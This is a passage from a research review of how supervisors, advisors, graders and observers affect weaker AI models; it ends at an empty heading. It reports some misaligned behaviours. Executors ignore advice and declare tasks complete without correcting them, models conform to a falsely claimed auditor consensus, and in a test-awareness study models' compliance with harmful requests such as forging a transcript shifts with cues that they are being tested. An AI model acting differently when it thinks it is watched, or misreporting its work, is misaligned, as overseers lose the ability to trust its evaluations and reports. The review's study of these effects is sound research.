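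Some of that gain may come from the extra round of revision that a negative review allows, which an executor working alone never gets. Giving the executor the extra round without advice would separate the effect of the revision from the effect of the advice.

Good timing made a small number of consultations more effective, but the amount of advice mattered too. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit from four consultations to ten, consulting at every opportunity solved 54.7% of the SWE-bench tasks, more than ARIA did. It used nearly twice as many consultations as ARIA and cost about $28 per pass through the 50 tasks, compared with $22 for ARIA. When they increased the penalty ARIA places on advice, it consulted 1.55 times per task and its success rate fell to 29.3%.

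On customer service, the larger budget lowered the success rate and raised the cost from about $9 to $14. A plan at the start also left the score 2.5 points below the executor's score without advice. This difference is one task out of 40, less than the usual variation between runs, so the plan more likely had no effect than caused harm. The best moments to consult also differed. ARIA made 82.2% of its customer-service consultations after the first three contact points but before the final review.

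On Terminal-Bench, the learned rule, the fixed rules and consulting at every opportunity all scored within a point of each other. Sowietzki and colleagues suggest that timing is easier to learn when similar decisions recur across tasks, and Terminal-Bench mixes very different kinds of work.

The experiment used one pair of models from one developer, 40 to 50 test tasks per benchmark and three runs of each condition. ARIA's 6.7-point lead over the fixed rules on SWE-bench amounts to 10 runs out of 150 and could be chance, but its 20-point lead over random timing is much less likely to be. At least one of the two models had already solved each SWE-bench training task alone. Training ARIA three times on the same benchmark produced rules that often differed on when to consult. The results are good evidence that timing can matter a great deal, but not that ARIA found the best timing.

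### The cost of interrupting

Interrupting an agent can rescue a run that would have failed or derail one that would have succeeded. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. A small critic model watched an agent and predicted whether it was about to fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. The critic was much smaller than the agents and gave no advice, so the experiment mainly measures how much the interruption itself harms performance.

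Interruptions help only if the agent's solo success rate is below the threshold from the revision formula, where *r* is now the share of failing runs they rescue and *d* the share of successful runs they derail. In a pilot on simulated household chores, interruptions rescued about 12% of Qwen3 8B's failing runs and derailed about 56% of its successful ones, so the threshold was 18%. The agent's solo success rate was about 11%, so the formula predicts a small gain. The best gain in the full test of 202 tasks was 2.8 points.

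The same agent answered 57.0% of questions correctly on HotPotQA, which requires combining several facts. Interrupting it at a random 20% of steps lowered its score to 48.3%, and interrupting it at half lowered the score to 41.7%. When interruptions could come only after the fifth step, it scored 53.0%. Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs in which the agent would have succeeded immediately. A single reversal often made the agent abandon a right answer and begin an unnecessary search.

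Accurate predictions of failure hardly helped. The critic distinguished failing runs from successful ones very well, but the agent scored 51.0% with it and 49.0% when it was interrupted at random at the same rate. A stronger model that explains what is wrong should rescue more runs than a warning alone, so these rates probably overstate the risk of consulting a real advisor. Even so, a developer should probably find out how often an agent succeeds alone before adding a supervisor that can interrupt it.

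Models that decide when to help seem to step in early. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), language models taught a student model that solved 43% of its mathematics, debugging and brain-teaser problems without help. The teachers intervened often and early, including on problems the student would have solved alone. Their help was moderately useful on the problem at hand. Human teachers waited longer before stepping in on the brain teasers.

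### Rare and late requests

Anthropic's advisor tool avoids unwanted interruptions by letting the executor choose when to call the advisor. But a model that can't detect its own mistakes may not call for help when it needs it. Sowietzki and colleagues tested a version of this arrangement by making the advisor one of the agents available to the orchestrator. The orchestrator could call the advisor repeatedly but did so only 0.41 times per task on SWE-bench, 0.61 on Terminal-Bench and 0.48 in customer service. Its calls also came late, with 77% of those on SWE-bench in the final third of the run, compared with 47% of ARIA's. In customer service, the figures were 76% and 7%.

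The few requests the orchestrator made seem to have been useful. The success rate on customer-service tasks rose from 72.5% to 87.5% with about one consultation for every two tasks, the same rate as with advice at every opportunity. On SWE-bench, the orchestrator did about as well with 0.41 consultations per task as it did with 2.5 at random moments. The comparison is imperfect because the advisor entered the workflow differently in this condition, but it suggests that the orchestrator's main problem was asking too rarely, and that asking at bad moments was a smaller one.

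Agents also asked for advice sparingly in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026). They could request it up to three times per task, but those that asked usually did so once. Consulting the advisor at a fixed step sometimes gave better results than letting the agent choose when to ask, depending on the step. A developer who fixes the schedule therefore has to tune it, and a schedule that suits one kind of task may not suit another.

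### Advice that the executor ignores

Well-timed advice helps only if the executor acts on it. Sowietzki and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the main cause of each failed run. Ignored advice accounted for 58% of SWE-bench failures under ARIA, compared with 47% under the fixed rules and 16% under random timing. The number of these failures also rose, from fewer than 20 runs under random timing to about 45 under ARIA.

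The increase probably comes from when ARIA consults. On SWE-bench, the executor ignored advice most often at the review before submission (36% to 40% of the time). ARIA also made most of its requests at that review, and advice seemed to help most there. An executor with a finished solution may resist changing it, much as models in earlier experiments resisted corrections when they could see their previous answer.

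People checked 40 of the classifications and agreed with 35, including only 7 of the 10 from ARIA's runs. They also examined runs in which the advisor's last message was that the work was off track. In every one, the executor had received the relevant advice but declared the task complete without making any correction. The teams that averaged their expert's view with those of other members at least moved partway towards the expert's view, which this executor did not.

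Better compliance would not have turned all these failures into successes. If it had, ARIA's success rate would have risen from 48% to about 78%, well above the 62% that the advisor achieved when it did the work itself. Some of the ignored advice was probably wrong or insufficient, and the executor may have been unable to carry out some of it.

Ignored advice was also mostly a problem in software repair. In customer service, the executor ignored less than 7% of the advice at any stage. When the orchestrator requested advice, ignored advice was not the main cause of any SWE-bench failure. Models may use advice more readily when they ask for it, but the orchestrator asked so rarely that there was little advice to ignore.

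### Specific instructions and general guidance

An executor may also fail to use advice because it can't turn a general recommendation into an action. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, the October 2026 study that trained small advisors on an executor's past failures, compared the two kinds of advice in a simulated online shop. The executor, Qwen3 4B, often bought the right product in the wrong size or color. Even with the best general strategy for each task, 69% of the points it lost came from options it had failed to select.

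Telling the executor to inspect all the option buttons and click every required one did not help. Naming the exact button to click, such as the size button labelled "xx-large", raised its score by 8.9 points on validation tasks. On the 500 test tasks, the trained advisor's full advice raised the share of perfect purchases from 3.8% to 23.2%. Telling the executor to verify the product type and price lowered its score by 1.85 points, because it began rejecting suitable products and searching again.

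The same executor misapplied general advice when it wrote database queries. The advisor raised the executor's accuracy from 40.0% to 43.1%, but 72 answers changed from right to wrong. Many of these errors came from following advice where it didn't fit, such as combining tables when the question needed only one. On the hardest questions, accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

For a much larger financial-research agent, the most valuable part of the advice was general guidance, such as covering every company named in the question. In a test on 100 questions, the agent's answers met 63.0% of the essential criteria without advice and 69.3% with it. Removing the general guidance lowered the score to 62.6%, erasing the gain. The study suggests that a large model can work out when a general rule applies, while a small one needs to be told.

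But the two executors did different tasks, so model size is not the only possible explanation. The shopping instructions already stated the required size and color, and a simple text-matching program could extract them. The advisor therefore helped the small executor by picking out details from the instructions, which would be much harder in financial research. A better test would give both kinds of advice to small and large executors on the same task. The study also ran each condition only once. Its advisors had 4 or 8 billion parameters, so the results concern the form of advice, not the effect of a stronger supervisor.

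Executors of different sizes can also have different habits to correct. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter critic by rewarding it when an agent succeeded after reading its advice. On web-research questions, Qwen3 4B benefited most from suggestions about what to search for, because it tended to stop before it had enough evidence. The larger Qwen3.8 27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, and benefited most from being told to answer. The agents chose when to ask for advice, so these comparisons don't prove that the advice caused the gains, but they suggest that the same advice can suit one model and distract another.

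Advice from a more capable model does not always suit the executor better. On 20 airline customer-service tasks, Qwen3.8 27B succeeded 74.4% of the time alone, 62.5% with advice from the much larger Kimi K3, and 78.1% with advice from the small critic, which was trained only on question answering. On 40 retail tasks, however, Kimi K3's advice helped most, raising the success rate from 50.3% to 59.7%, compared with 58.1% with the critic's advice. Kimi K3 was not trained as an advisor, so the airline result may be due more to advice that suited the executor poorly than to Kimi K3's greater ability.

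## Whether the benefit lasts once the supervisor is gone

A supervisor usually has a lasting effect only through training. Developers often want that effect because once a cheap model has learned what an expensive model would advise, they no longer have to pay for the advice. But a model trained with a supervisor available may learn to ask for help instead of solving problems itself.

### Reliance and dependence

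A model relies on its supervisor if it performs worse when the supervisor is unavailable. Reliance differs from dependence, because a model that relies on help can still perform better alone than if it had never had help.

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems before training. After training with an expert, it solves 70% with the expert's help and 55% alone. The 15-point drop measures reliance. To tell whether the model is also dependent, we need to compare it with a copy trained on the same problems without the expert. If the copy solves 60%, the expert's help left the model 5 points worse than training without it would have, even though the model improved. If the copy solves 50%, the help produced a lasting gain of 5 points.

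For a fair test, both versions should start from the same parameters and get the same amount of training. Researchers should also train each version more than once, because results vary by chance from run to run.

### Training with experts that gradually disappear

Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *EAPO*, using reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded right answers. The learner was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and its experts were three copies of the stronger QwQ-32B. The learner could reason by itself, send questions to one or more experts at once, or give its final answer. It solved easy problems alone, but on harder ones it asked all three experts the same question and compared their replies, or broke the problem into parts and asked about each.

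The learner consulted the experts often at first and much less later. Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it was absorbing the experts' knowledge, but their procedure would probably have produced a decline anyway. At training step *s*, an expert's reply reached the learner with probability 1/*s*, so at step 100 only one reply in a hundred got through. The number of turns allowed per problem also fell. Asking used up a turn and usually got no reply, so a learner rewarded for right answers had a reason to stop asking even if its mathematics had not improved.

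The learner's score without experts is better evidence. It averaged 64.1% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, compared with 42.5% before training and 59.2% after reinforcement learning without experts. Training with experts thus improved the learner's unaided score by 4.9 points more than training without them, rather than making it dependent on their help. The gain was about 3 points on two of the sets and 9 points on the third. With Qwen3 8B as the learner, the gain was 4.5 points. The original learner also gained about 2 points on seven benchmarks outside mathematics, although all its training problems were mathematical.

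The comparison did not equalize computation, since the learner with experts also had help from three larger models during training. The problem sets were small. Song and colleagues report a variance for each score, but it measures how much scores differed between problems, not how much the result would change if they repeated the training.

Imitating the experts did not produce the same gain. When the learner trained on expert solutions instead of solving problems itself, it scored 43.2% if training adjusted only a small set of added parameters and 35.3% if training adjusted all of them. The second score is 7 points below the learner's score before any training.

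### Stronger experts and copies of the learner

Copies of the learner should have worked as experts too if the benefit came merely from discussing problems with other models. Song and colleagues first tried copies without any training. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 56.2% alone and 54.1% when it could consult three copies of itself. The 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse, while QwQ-32B gained about 2 points. The proposed explanation is that copies tend to repeat the same mistakes, so their answers add little information.

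They then trained the 7-billion-parameter learner with different experts and tested it alone.

| Experts during training | Score alone afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2 |
| Copies of the learner (7B) | 58.9 |
| Llama 8B | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 61.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 64.1 |

Copies gave no benefit and the largest expert gave the most, which is good evidence that the lasting gain came from the experts' knowledge rather than the extra rounds of discussion. Llama 8B is about the learner's size, so its small advantage over the copies may come from knowing different things. Differences of 1 or 2 points could also be due to chance.

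The timing of the help seems to have mattered more than its amount. When Song and colleagues let through a constant 2% of replies, which matched the total help in the main experiment, the learner scored only 59.7%. Withdrawing the experts more slowly gave 62.8%, and withdrawing them faster gave 59.8%.

The main schedule gave the learner surprisingly little help. If the learner asked equally often throughout, it would get only about as many supervisor replies in 300 training steps as in six steps of full access, and nearly half of them would come in the first ten steps. A few good early examples may have improved the rest of the training. But a gain of almost 5 points from so little help needs to be replicated before developers rely on this schedule.

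### Estimating what will remain without a hint

Researchers can also estimate how much a model relies on help before they take it away. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for hints, which are pieces of guidance added to a question during training. It takes a correct answer that the model wrote after reading a hint and calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same answer without the hint. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is the answer's hint reliance. If *ρ* is the average hint reliance of the model's correct answers, then:

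success rate without the hint ≥ success rate with the hint × e^(−*ρ*)

A model that solves a problem 80% of the time with a hint will solve it at least 49% of the time without the hint if *ρ* is 0.5, and at least 11% of the time if *ρ* is 2. The actual rate can be higher, because the model may find the answer by a route it rarely takes when it has the hint. *ρ* would probably be low for a reminder of a method the model already knows, and high for a hint that gives away a step it could never find. The formula measures how much the model relies on the hint at that moment, so it can't show whether a model trained without hints would have done better.

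Hints may also work better if they are temporary. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), models trained with hints that gradually disappeared averaged 62.6 on tests without hints, compared with 60.8 for models that had hints throughout. The study treats this as evidence against dependence on hints, but dependence could also explain the lower score after constant hints. Whether constant hints helped or hurt depends on how a model that never had hints would score. If it scored 59, both kinds of hints would have helped, but if it scored 62, constant hints would have left the model worse off.

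The same study put deliberate errors into the hints for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's scores fell by at most 3.9 points on one set of competition problems and 2.7 on an easier set. False hints probably did little lasting harm because the rewards depended on the final answer. An attempt that followed a false hint to a wrong answer received no reward, so training did not reinforce it, whereas training a model to imitate a mistaken teacher reinforces the teacher's mistakes.

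Some developers intend the small model to keep relying on the larger one. *Learning to Ask* (2026) trains a small model to get information from a larger model within a budget, and describes a similar method, by Zeng and colleagues, that also limits what private information the small model shares. How well the small model performs alone still matters if the larger model becomes unavailable or too expensive, and the pair's score doesn't measure that.

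### Whether a stronger teacher teaches better

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) trains on solutions written by a larger one (the teacher) and then works alone. A stronger teacher makes fewer mistakes, but its solutions may contain steps that the student can't learn to reproduce.

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this by training ten student models on solutions to problems from a set of 7,500. They measured what they call the learnability gap in two ways. The *large-teacher gap* is the student's score after training on solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher, minus its score after training on solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one. The *long-reasoning gap* is the student's score after training on long solutions, in which the teacher reconsiders and checks its steps, minus its score after training on short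 solutions from a teacher of the same size. A negative gap means the smaller teacher or the shorter solutions produced the better student. The table gives both gaps in percentage points, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Large-teacher gap | Long-reasoning gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −3.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.8 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.3 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +6.6 | +1.7 |
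| Qwen2.5 14B | +3.0 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +6.5 | +13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.9 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.5 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.3 | +3.8 |

All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did worse with long solutions, while all five larger ones did better. The evidence against large teachers is weaker, because only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher, one of them by just 0.8 points, which is little more than a single question on the smallest benchmark. The length and complexity of the reasoning were therefore a clearer problem for small students than the teacher's size.

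Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the background knowledge to follow long solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter student specialized in mathematics had a smaller gap than a general student of the same size, which fits this explanation. Mixing long and short solutions helped. With one long solution for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9%, compared with 43.4% for short solutions alone and 40.3% for long ones alone.

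### How much the gap matters in practice

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, accept that the gap exists but argue that such experiments are of little use to a developer choosing a teacher. Their most serious objection is that Li and colleagues did not compare the students with the same models before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiment with the published data and code and found that distillation had made most of the students worse, so the gap mainly reflects which teacher did less damage. They also found that the apparent success of one published remedy for the gap came largely from training settings that changed the student less.

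Another objection is that the original experiment trained students only on problems that both teachers had solved. This allows a fair comparison of the teachers' explanations, but it removes the problems that only the stronger teacher could solve. Some students were also larger than their teachers, which is of little use to a developer who wants a cheaper model.

Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore ran a new test on 15 reasoning tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, choosing tasks on which the teachers were far better than the students. Each student was smaller than its teachers and learned from every problem its teacher solved. When the researchers compared 14- and 72-billion-parameter teachers, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks. On 8 of the 11, the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher, showing the capacity gap. When they compared long and short reasoning, distillation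 reliably helped on 10 tasks, and the gap appeared on only 2 of them.

So the gap was still common when the teachers differed in size, and the reply makes a stronger case about long reasoning than about large teachers. Kajitsuka and colleagues nevertheless recommend the stronger teacher when the teachers' own scores differ greatly and distillation is known to help. This advice rests mainly on two tasks, completing sequences of brackets and sorting words, where the better teacher produced students at least as good as the other teacher's at every size. Its advantage largely disappeared when both teachers supplied solutions to the same problems, so it had helped mostly by solving more problems (1.3 to 1.8 times as many), not by explaining them better. The tests had only about 100 questions per task, and most results came from a single training run.

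### Teachers that show their reasoning

A teacher's size and accuracy may matter less than whether it writes out its reasoning. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao et al., 2025) compared two teachers for a 7-billion-parameter student. One had only 1.5 billion parameters but had learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning, while the other had 32 billion and no such training. The student solved 60.2% of the problems on a math benchmark before training, 71.2% after learning from the small teacher and 67.2% after learning from the large one.

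The small teacher was less accurate than the student, but even its solutions with wrong answers were useful for training. The student scored 70.2% after training only on those and 79.0% after training only on solutions with right answers. Training the student directly with reinforcement learning gave 80.2%. The student probably learned a way of working more than facts or methods. In one example, the student's solution grew from 307 to 984 tokens, kept the structure of the teacher's solution and corrected the teacher's arithmetic.

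A teacher could be too weak to help. Unfiltered solutions from a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters lowered the student's score to 52.0%, but the teacher's correct solutions alone raised it to 69.2%. Larger reasoning teachers helped more, but with diminishing returns.

These results are compatible with the finding that long reasoning harms small students, because Yuan and colleagues tested only students with at least 7 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues also found long reasoning better at that size. The results also don't show that a weak teacher is best for a weak student, since the students in the main experiments were larger than their reasoning teachers. A student that already has most of the necessary ability may need only a pattern to follow, but a much weaker one may need knowledge that only a stronger teacher has.

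### Why a more accurate grader can teach more slowly

A supervisor can also teach by grading the learner's answers. Christiano argued for a more capable overseer on the grounds that it catches more flaws, so its grades reward the right things. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a learner can still improve slowly from accurate grades if those grades hardly differ.

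During training, the learner writes several answers, a grader scores them, and those that score above the learner's average become more likely. A grader's accuracy is the share of pairs of answers that it ranks correctly. Its *reward variance* is the average squared distance between each answer's score and the learner's average score, weighted by how likely the learner is to write each answer. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, so a grader can have perfect accuracy and almost no variance.

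Suppose a learner is equally likely to write four answers, A to D, and two graders score them between 0 and 1.

| Answer | True value | Accurate grader | Less accurate grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| B | 2 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| C | 1 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| D | 0 | 0.47 | 0.1 |

The accurate grader ranks all six pairs correctly, while the other ranks five correctly because it puts C above B. Both give an average score of 0.5, but the variance is 0.0005 for the accurate grader and 0.1 for the other. Answer A scores 0.03 above average with the accurate grader and 0.4 above with the other, so the less accurate grader pushes the learner towards A about 13 times as strongly. Even after subtracting the harm from misranking B and C, a small training step with the less accurate grader raises the expected true value of the learner's answers ten times as much as a step with the accurate one.

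Multiplying the accurate grader's scores by a constant would speed up learning in this example, so Razin and colleagues put all graders on a common scale before comparing them. A grader can still have low variance on that scale if it reserves its highest and lowest scores for answers that this learner almost never writes. For example, an expert grader might distinguish between good and excellent proofs but give nearly the same low score to every attempt by a beginner.

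Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time needed to improve the learner's answers by a given amount. The limit is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so if variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit grows tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified learner, that training with a perfectly accurate grader can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a high score to one good answer. A grader that is better for one learner can also be worse for another, because each learner writes different answers. Neither a grader's general ability nor its benchmark accuracy is therefore enough to predict how well it will teach a particular model.

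Their experiments used a learner with 2.8 billion parameters and another model's scores in place of the true value of each answer. One grader ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. It improved the learner much more slowly than less accurate graders did, including one that ranked only 66% of the learner's own answers correctly but had a variance of 0.630. Early in training, an imperfect grader worked better than the true values, whose variance was 0.256. After one pass through the training problems, the correlation between variance and improvement was 0.83. However, the researchers tested only a few graders, and they had built one of them specifically to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

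Accuracy becomes more important as training continues. In the four-answer example, both graders give A the highest score, so both eventually lead the learner to the best answer. If the less accurate grader had scored D highest, the learner would have ended up giving the worst answer, and the grader's high variance would have made this happen faster. In the experiments, gains from imperfect graders levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Of four publicly available graders, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own scores, but it was so inaccurate that the answers improved less than those scores suggested.

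Low variance also explains why a learner may need help with hard problems even when the grader is perfect. If every answer to a problem is wrong, they all earn the same reward, and training has nothing to reinforce. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a hint from a known solution only when all the sampled answers to a problem earn the same reward. With the hint, some attempts may succeed, and training can then favor them over the failures. The method stops giving hints for a problem once the learner's unaided answers to it include both successes and failures, whereas *EAPO* withdrew its experts on a fixed schedule.

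## Whether being watched or compared changes performance by itself

In the experiments so far, the supervisor always supplied something, such as an answer, a plan, a grade or a solution to learn from. A silent observer can affect the weaker model only if the prompt mentions it, and the mention affects performance only if it changes how often the weaker model is right.

### Three findings about people

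Researchers borrow their ideas about the effects of being watched or compared from studies of people. The *Hawthorne effect* is a change in people's behavior caused by knowing that someone is observing them. It is named after a factory near Chicago where workers' output reportedly rose during experiments in the 1920s and 1930s, although later analysts have disputed how much of the rise was due to observation. *Social facilitation* is the tendency to do easy or well-practiced tasks better in front of others, and difficult ones worse.

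*Social loafing* is the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. Max Ringelmann reported in 1913 that people pulling together exerted less force per person as the group grew. Part of that loss came from poor coordination, but in 1979 Bibb Latané and colleagues found that people also shouted and clapped less loudly when they merely believed others were joining in.

Explanations of why people perform differently when watched or compared usually involve excitement, worry about being judged and the wish to save effort. A model doesn't tire or gain anything by saving effort, and each token it writes takes about the same computation whether or not the prompt mentions an observer. Mentioning one may still change the model's output, because its training text includes many examples of people writing for examiners, or because human raters rewarded certain kinds of answer. A model can also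 write less reasoning or make fewer tool calls, so researchers could measure the equivalent of loafing directly.

### Auditors that express no opinion

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on accuracy. Shehata and Li tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for what they call cognitive loafing. Each model had to find an identification code by linking three facts scattered through a computer log full of irrelevant entries. The models also received a background text from GAIA, SWE-bench or Multi-Challenge (a set of long conversations), but did not have to do the benchmark's task. Every prompt included a wrong code, presented as a preliminary guess.

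The prompt then named one, two, three or five other models as auditors that would evaluate the answer and correct its errors. No auditor took part. A single auditor had no stated opinion, but with two or more, the prompt added that they had already agreed on the wrong code. The table gives accuracy in percent for the two models whose scores changed substantially.

| Model and background text | No auditor | One auditor, no opinion | Two auditors, wrong code | Five auditors, wrong code |
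|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |

Claude stayed within 2 points of its original score regardless of the number of auditors in the prompt. In eight of the nine combinations of model and background, adding one auditor without an opinion changed average accuracy by at most 4 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant. The prompt included a promise that the auditor would correct errors, which might encourage a person to loaf, so the nearly unchanged scores are also evidence against loafing.

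The exception is GPT-5.4 with the conversations, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. It adopted the wrong code in only 7% of those runs and gave neither code in about two thirds. Shehata and Li describe this as disengagement from the task, but the model may have been responding to the conversation instead of the log question. Even with no auditor, Claude found the code in only 52% of the conversation prompts, while it always did with the other backgrounds, so the conversations may distract models for reasons unrelated to being watched.

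### The claimed threshold and the word "loafing"

Shehata and Li define an "interaction depth limit" as the smallest number of auditors at which accuracy falls below 50%, and report a limit of at most two for GPT-5.4. But two is also the number at which the prompt first includes a claim that the auditors support the wrong code. The experiment didn't test one auditor who endorsed the wrong code or two auditors with no stated opinion, so it can't separate the effect of the number of auditors from the effect of their supposed opinion. Shehata and Li conclude that the expected consensus caused the collapse, not the mere presence of an auditor. Their result therefore resembles the earlier experiments in which models followed a unanimous wrong majority.

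They also propose a law for the decline:

accuracy = accuracy without auditors × e^(−*HL*/*γ*)

Here *H* is the difficulty of the task, *γ* is the model's resilience and *L* is the "social load", which grows with every auditor. The law predicts that accuracy keeps falling as the load grows, but in five of the six rows above, accuracy was higher with five auditors than with two. Shehata and Li point out that the larger groups differed in their mixture of models as well as in their number of auditors.

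Adding auditors doesn't steadily lower accuracy when they are all the same model, either. With GAIA texts, going from three auditors to five lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 53% to 43% when all the auditors were Claude, but raised it from 70% to 77% when all were Gemini. The data illustrate the law but don't test it, because the researchers inferred how much load each auditor adds from the accuracy lost in the same experiment and did not fit the law's coefficients.

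The study's measures give little support for calling this behavior "loafing". Its loafing rate is the share of runs in which the model adopted the wrong code, regardless of how much work it did first. No measure counts how much reasoning the model wrote. The closest is a 1-to-5 score for how many of the three facts its reasoning cited. With SWE-bench texts, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 4.94 without auditors to 3.40 with two, proportionally much less than its accuracy, which fell from 100% to 23%. In many runs the model apparently found the relevant facts and still reported the wrong code, which is conformity more than a lack of effort.

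A low score doesn't prove a lack of effort either. With GAIA texts, GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.07 when no auditor was present and all its answers were right. It had evidently solved the problem without writing out the steps, and Shehata and Li accept that their measure can't detect missing work in such cases.

### Why larger teams add little

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna use the name of the rope-pulling effect for a different kind of loss. They asked how many independent answers a team really provides. If *N* agents give answers with an average correlation of *ρ*, then:

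effective team size = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

On a set of hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU, answers from copies of Qwen2.5 7B had a correlation of about 0.97 before the copies exchanged any answers, which makes thirty copies equivalent to 1.03 independent agents. They gave the same answers because they were copies of the same model. Loafing can't explain the low equivalent number, because the agents had not yet seen one another's work.

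Communication increased the overlap on GSM-Hard, a set of mathematics problems with numerical answers. By a related measure based on the variety of answers, thirty agents were equivalent to about 1.8 agents when they debated, compared with about 6 when each agent reread only its own answer or read answers to unrelated questions.

The individual agents did not get worse, unlike in social loafing, where each member contributes less. On GSM-Hard, more of their answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, a net gain of about 8 percentage points. Having agents reconsider their answers without any information from peers raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and having them debate instead changed accuracy by no more than 3 points.

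Thirty agents that are all correct give the same answer, so lower variety is not always a loss. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured whether agents were right and wrong on the same questions, and found that effective team size levelled off by this measure too. Telling agents to try harder would not address the cause they identify. Their most useful remedy was to combine models from different families.

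A capable model can work in a team without losing much accuracy. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) took tasks that each model had solved alone and gave them to the same model in a team where nothing went wrong. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 97.9% of its tasks and Gemini 4 Argon on 96.8%, but the weaker gpt-oss-120b succeeded on only 64.6%.

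That contrast does not establish that the presence of teammates harms weaker models more, because the teammates also held some of the facts, and each model had to collect information it had received in full when working alone. The selection of tasks also matters, because a model that solves a task once may fail it on a second solo attempt, and less reliable models will do so more often. Repeating the solo runs would show how much of gpt-oss-120b's loss came from working in a team.

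### Changes in language and compliance

Observation can change how a model writes. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), Covas and Hidalgo Toledo had groups of four GPT-5.2 agents debate whether AI is conscious. They ran 20 debates under each of five descriptions of the audience and measured word variety, the number of different words divided by the total. The table gives the average rise in variety from the first round to the last and the average message length.

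| What the agents were told | Rise in word variety (%) | Characters per message |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating them | 24.9 | 1,205 |
| They are being monitored and evaluated, with no university named | 24.2 | 1,208 |
| An advanced automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating them | 22.2 | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring them | 20.6 | 1,198 |
| University researchers are the audience but are not monitoring them | 17.7 | 1,239 |

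Only the difference in variety between the first and last rows was statistically significant. The differences between monitoring by researchers and no monitoring, and between human and AI observers, were not. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo nevertheless suggest that human observers have a stronger effect, perhaps because models learn from human feedback during training. The result for message length is statistically clearer, but the audience condition made messages only about 3% longer.

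The researchers report that a second run reproduced the averages for four of the conditions, matching three to the first decimal place and the other within half a point. Given how much the debates varied, two independent sets of 20 would typically differ by more than that, so the finding still needs an independent replication. In a close reading, they found that monitored agents used more numbered lists and headings but did not make better arguments.

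A model may also respond to signs that it is taking a test. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, looked for internal activity that accompanied remarks such as "the user might be testing me". They then edited the weights of three open 32-billion-parameter models to make such reasoning more or less common. The table shows how often the models carried out harmful requests that named a real university, such as a request to forge a Stanford transcript.

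| Model | Unedited (%) | Test awareness raised (%) | Test awareness suppressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2 | 56.3 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3 | 20.1 | 22.2 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 12.0 | 27.5 | 9.4 |

Editing the models' parameters to raise test awareness made two models much more compliant and barely changed Qwen3's compliance. Suppressing test awareness doubled Qwen3's compliance but lowered the other two models'. Some of this may be a side effect of the editing itself, but the unedited models also responded to cues in the request. QwQ complied with 69.7% of requests when the institution had an obviously invented name such as "Test University", about twice its rate for real institutions. On two other sets of harmful requests, where another model judged compliance, the edits produced no significant change.

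None of this shows that observation makes a model more or less accurate. A debate about consciousness has no answer key, and a model can add headings and use more varied words while repeating the same mistakes. Willingness to forge a transcript is also separate from the ability to solve an equation. Refusals usually count as wrong answers, so a model that refuses more often can score lower without losing any ability. Measuring an effect on accuracy requires asking questions with known answers, both with and without mentioning an observer.

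### Being told that a peer is ahead

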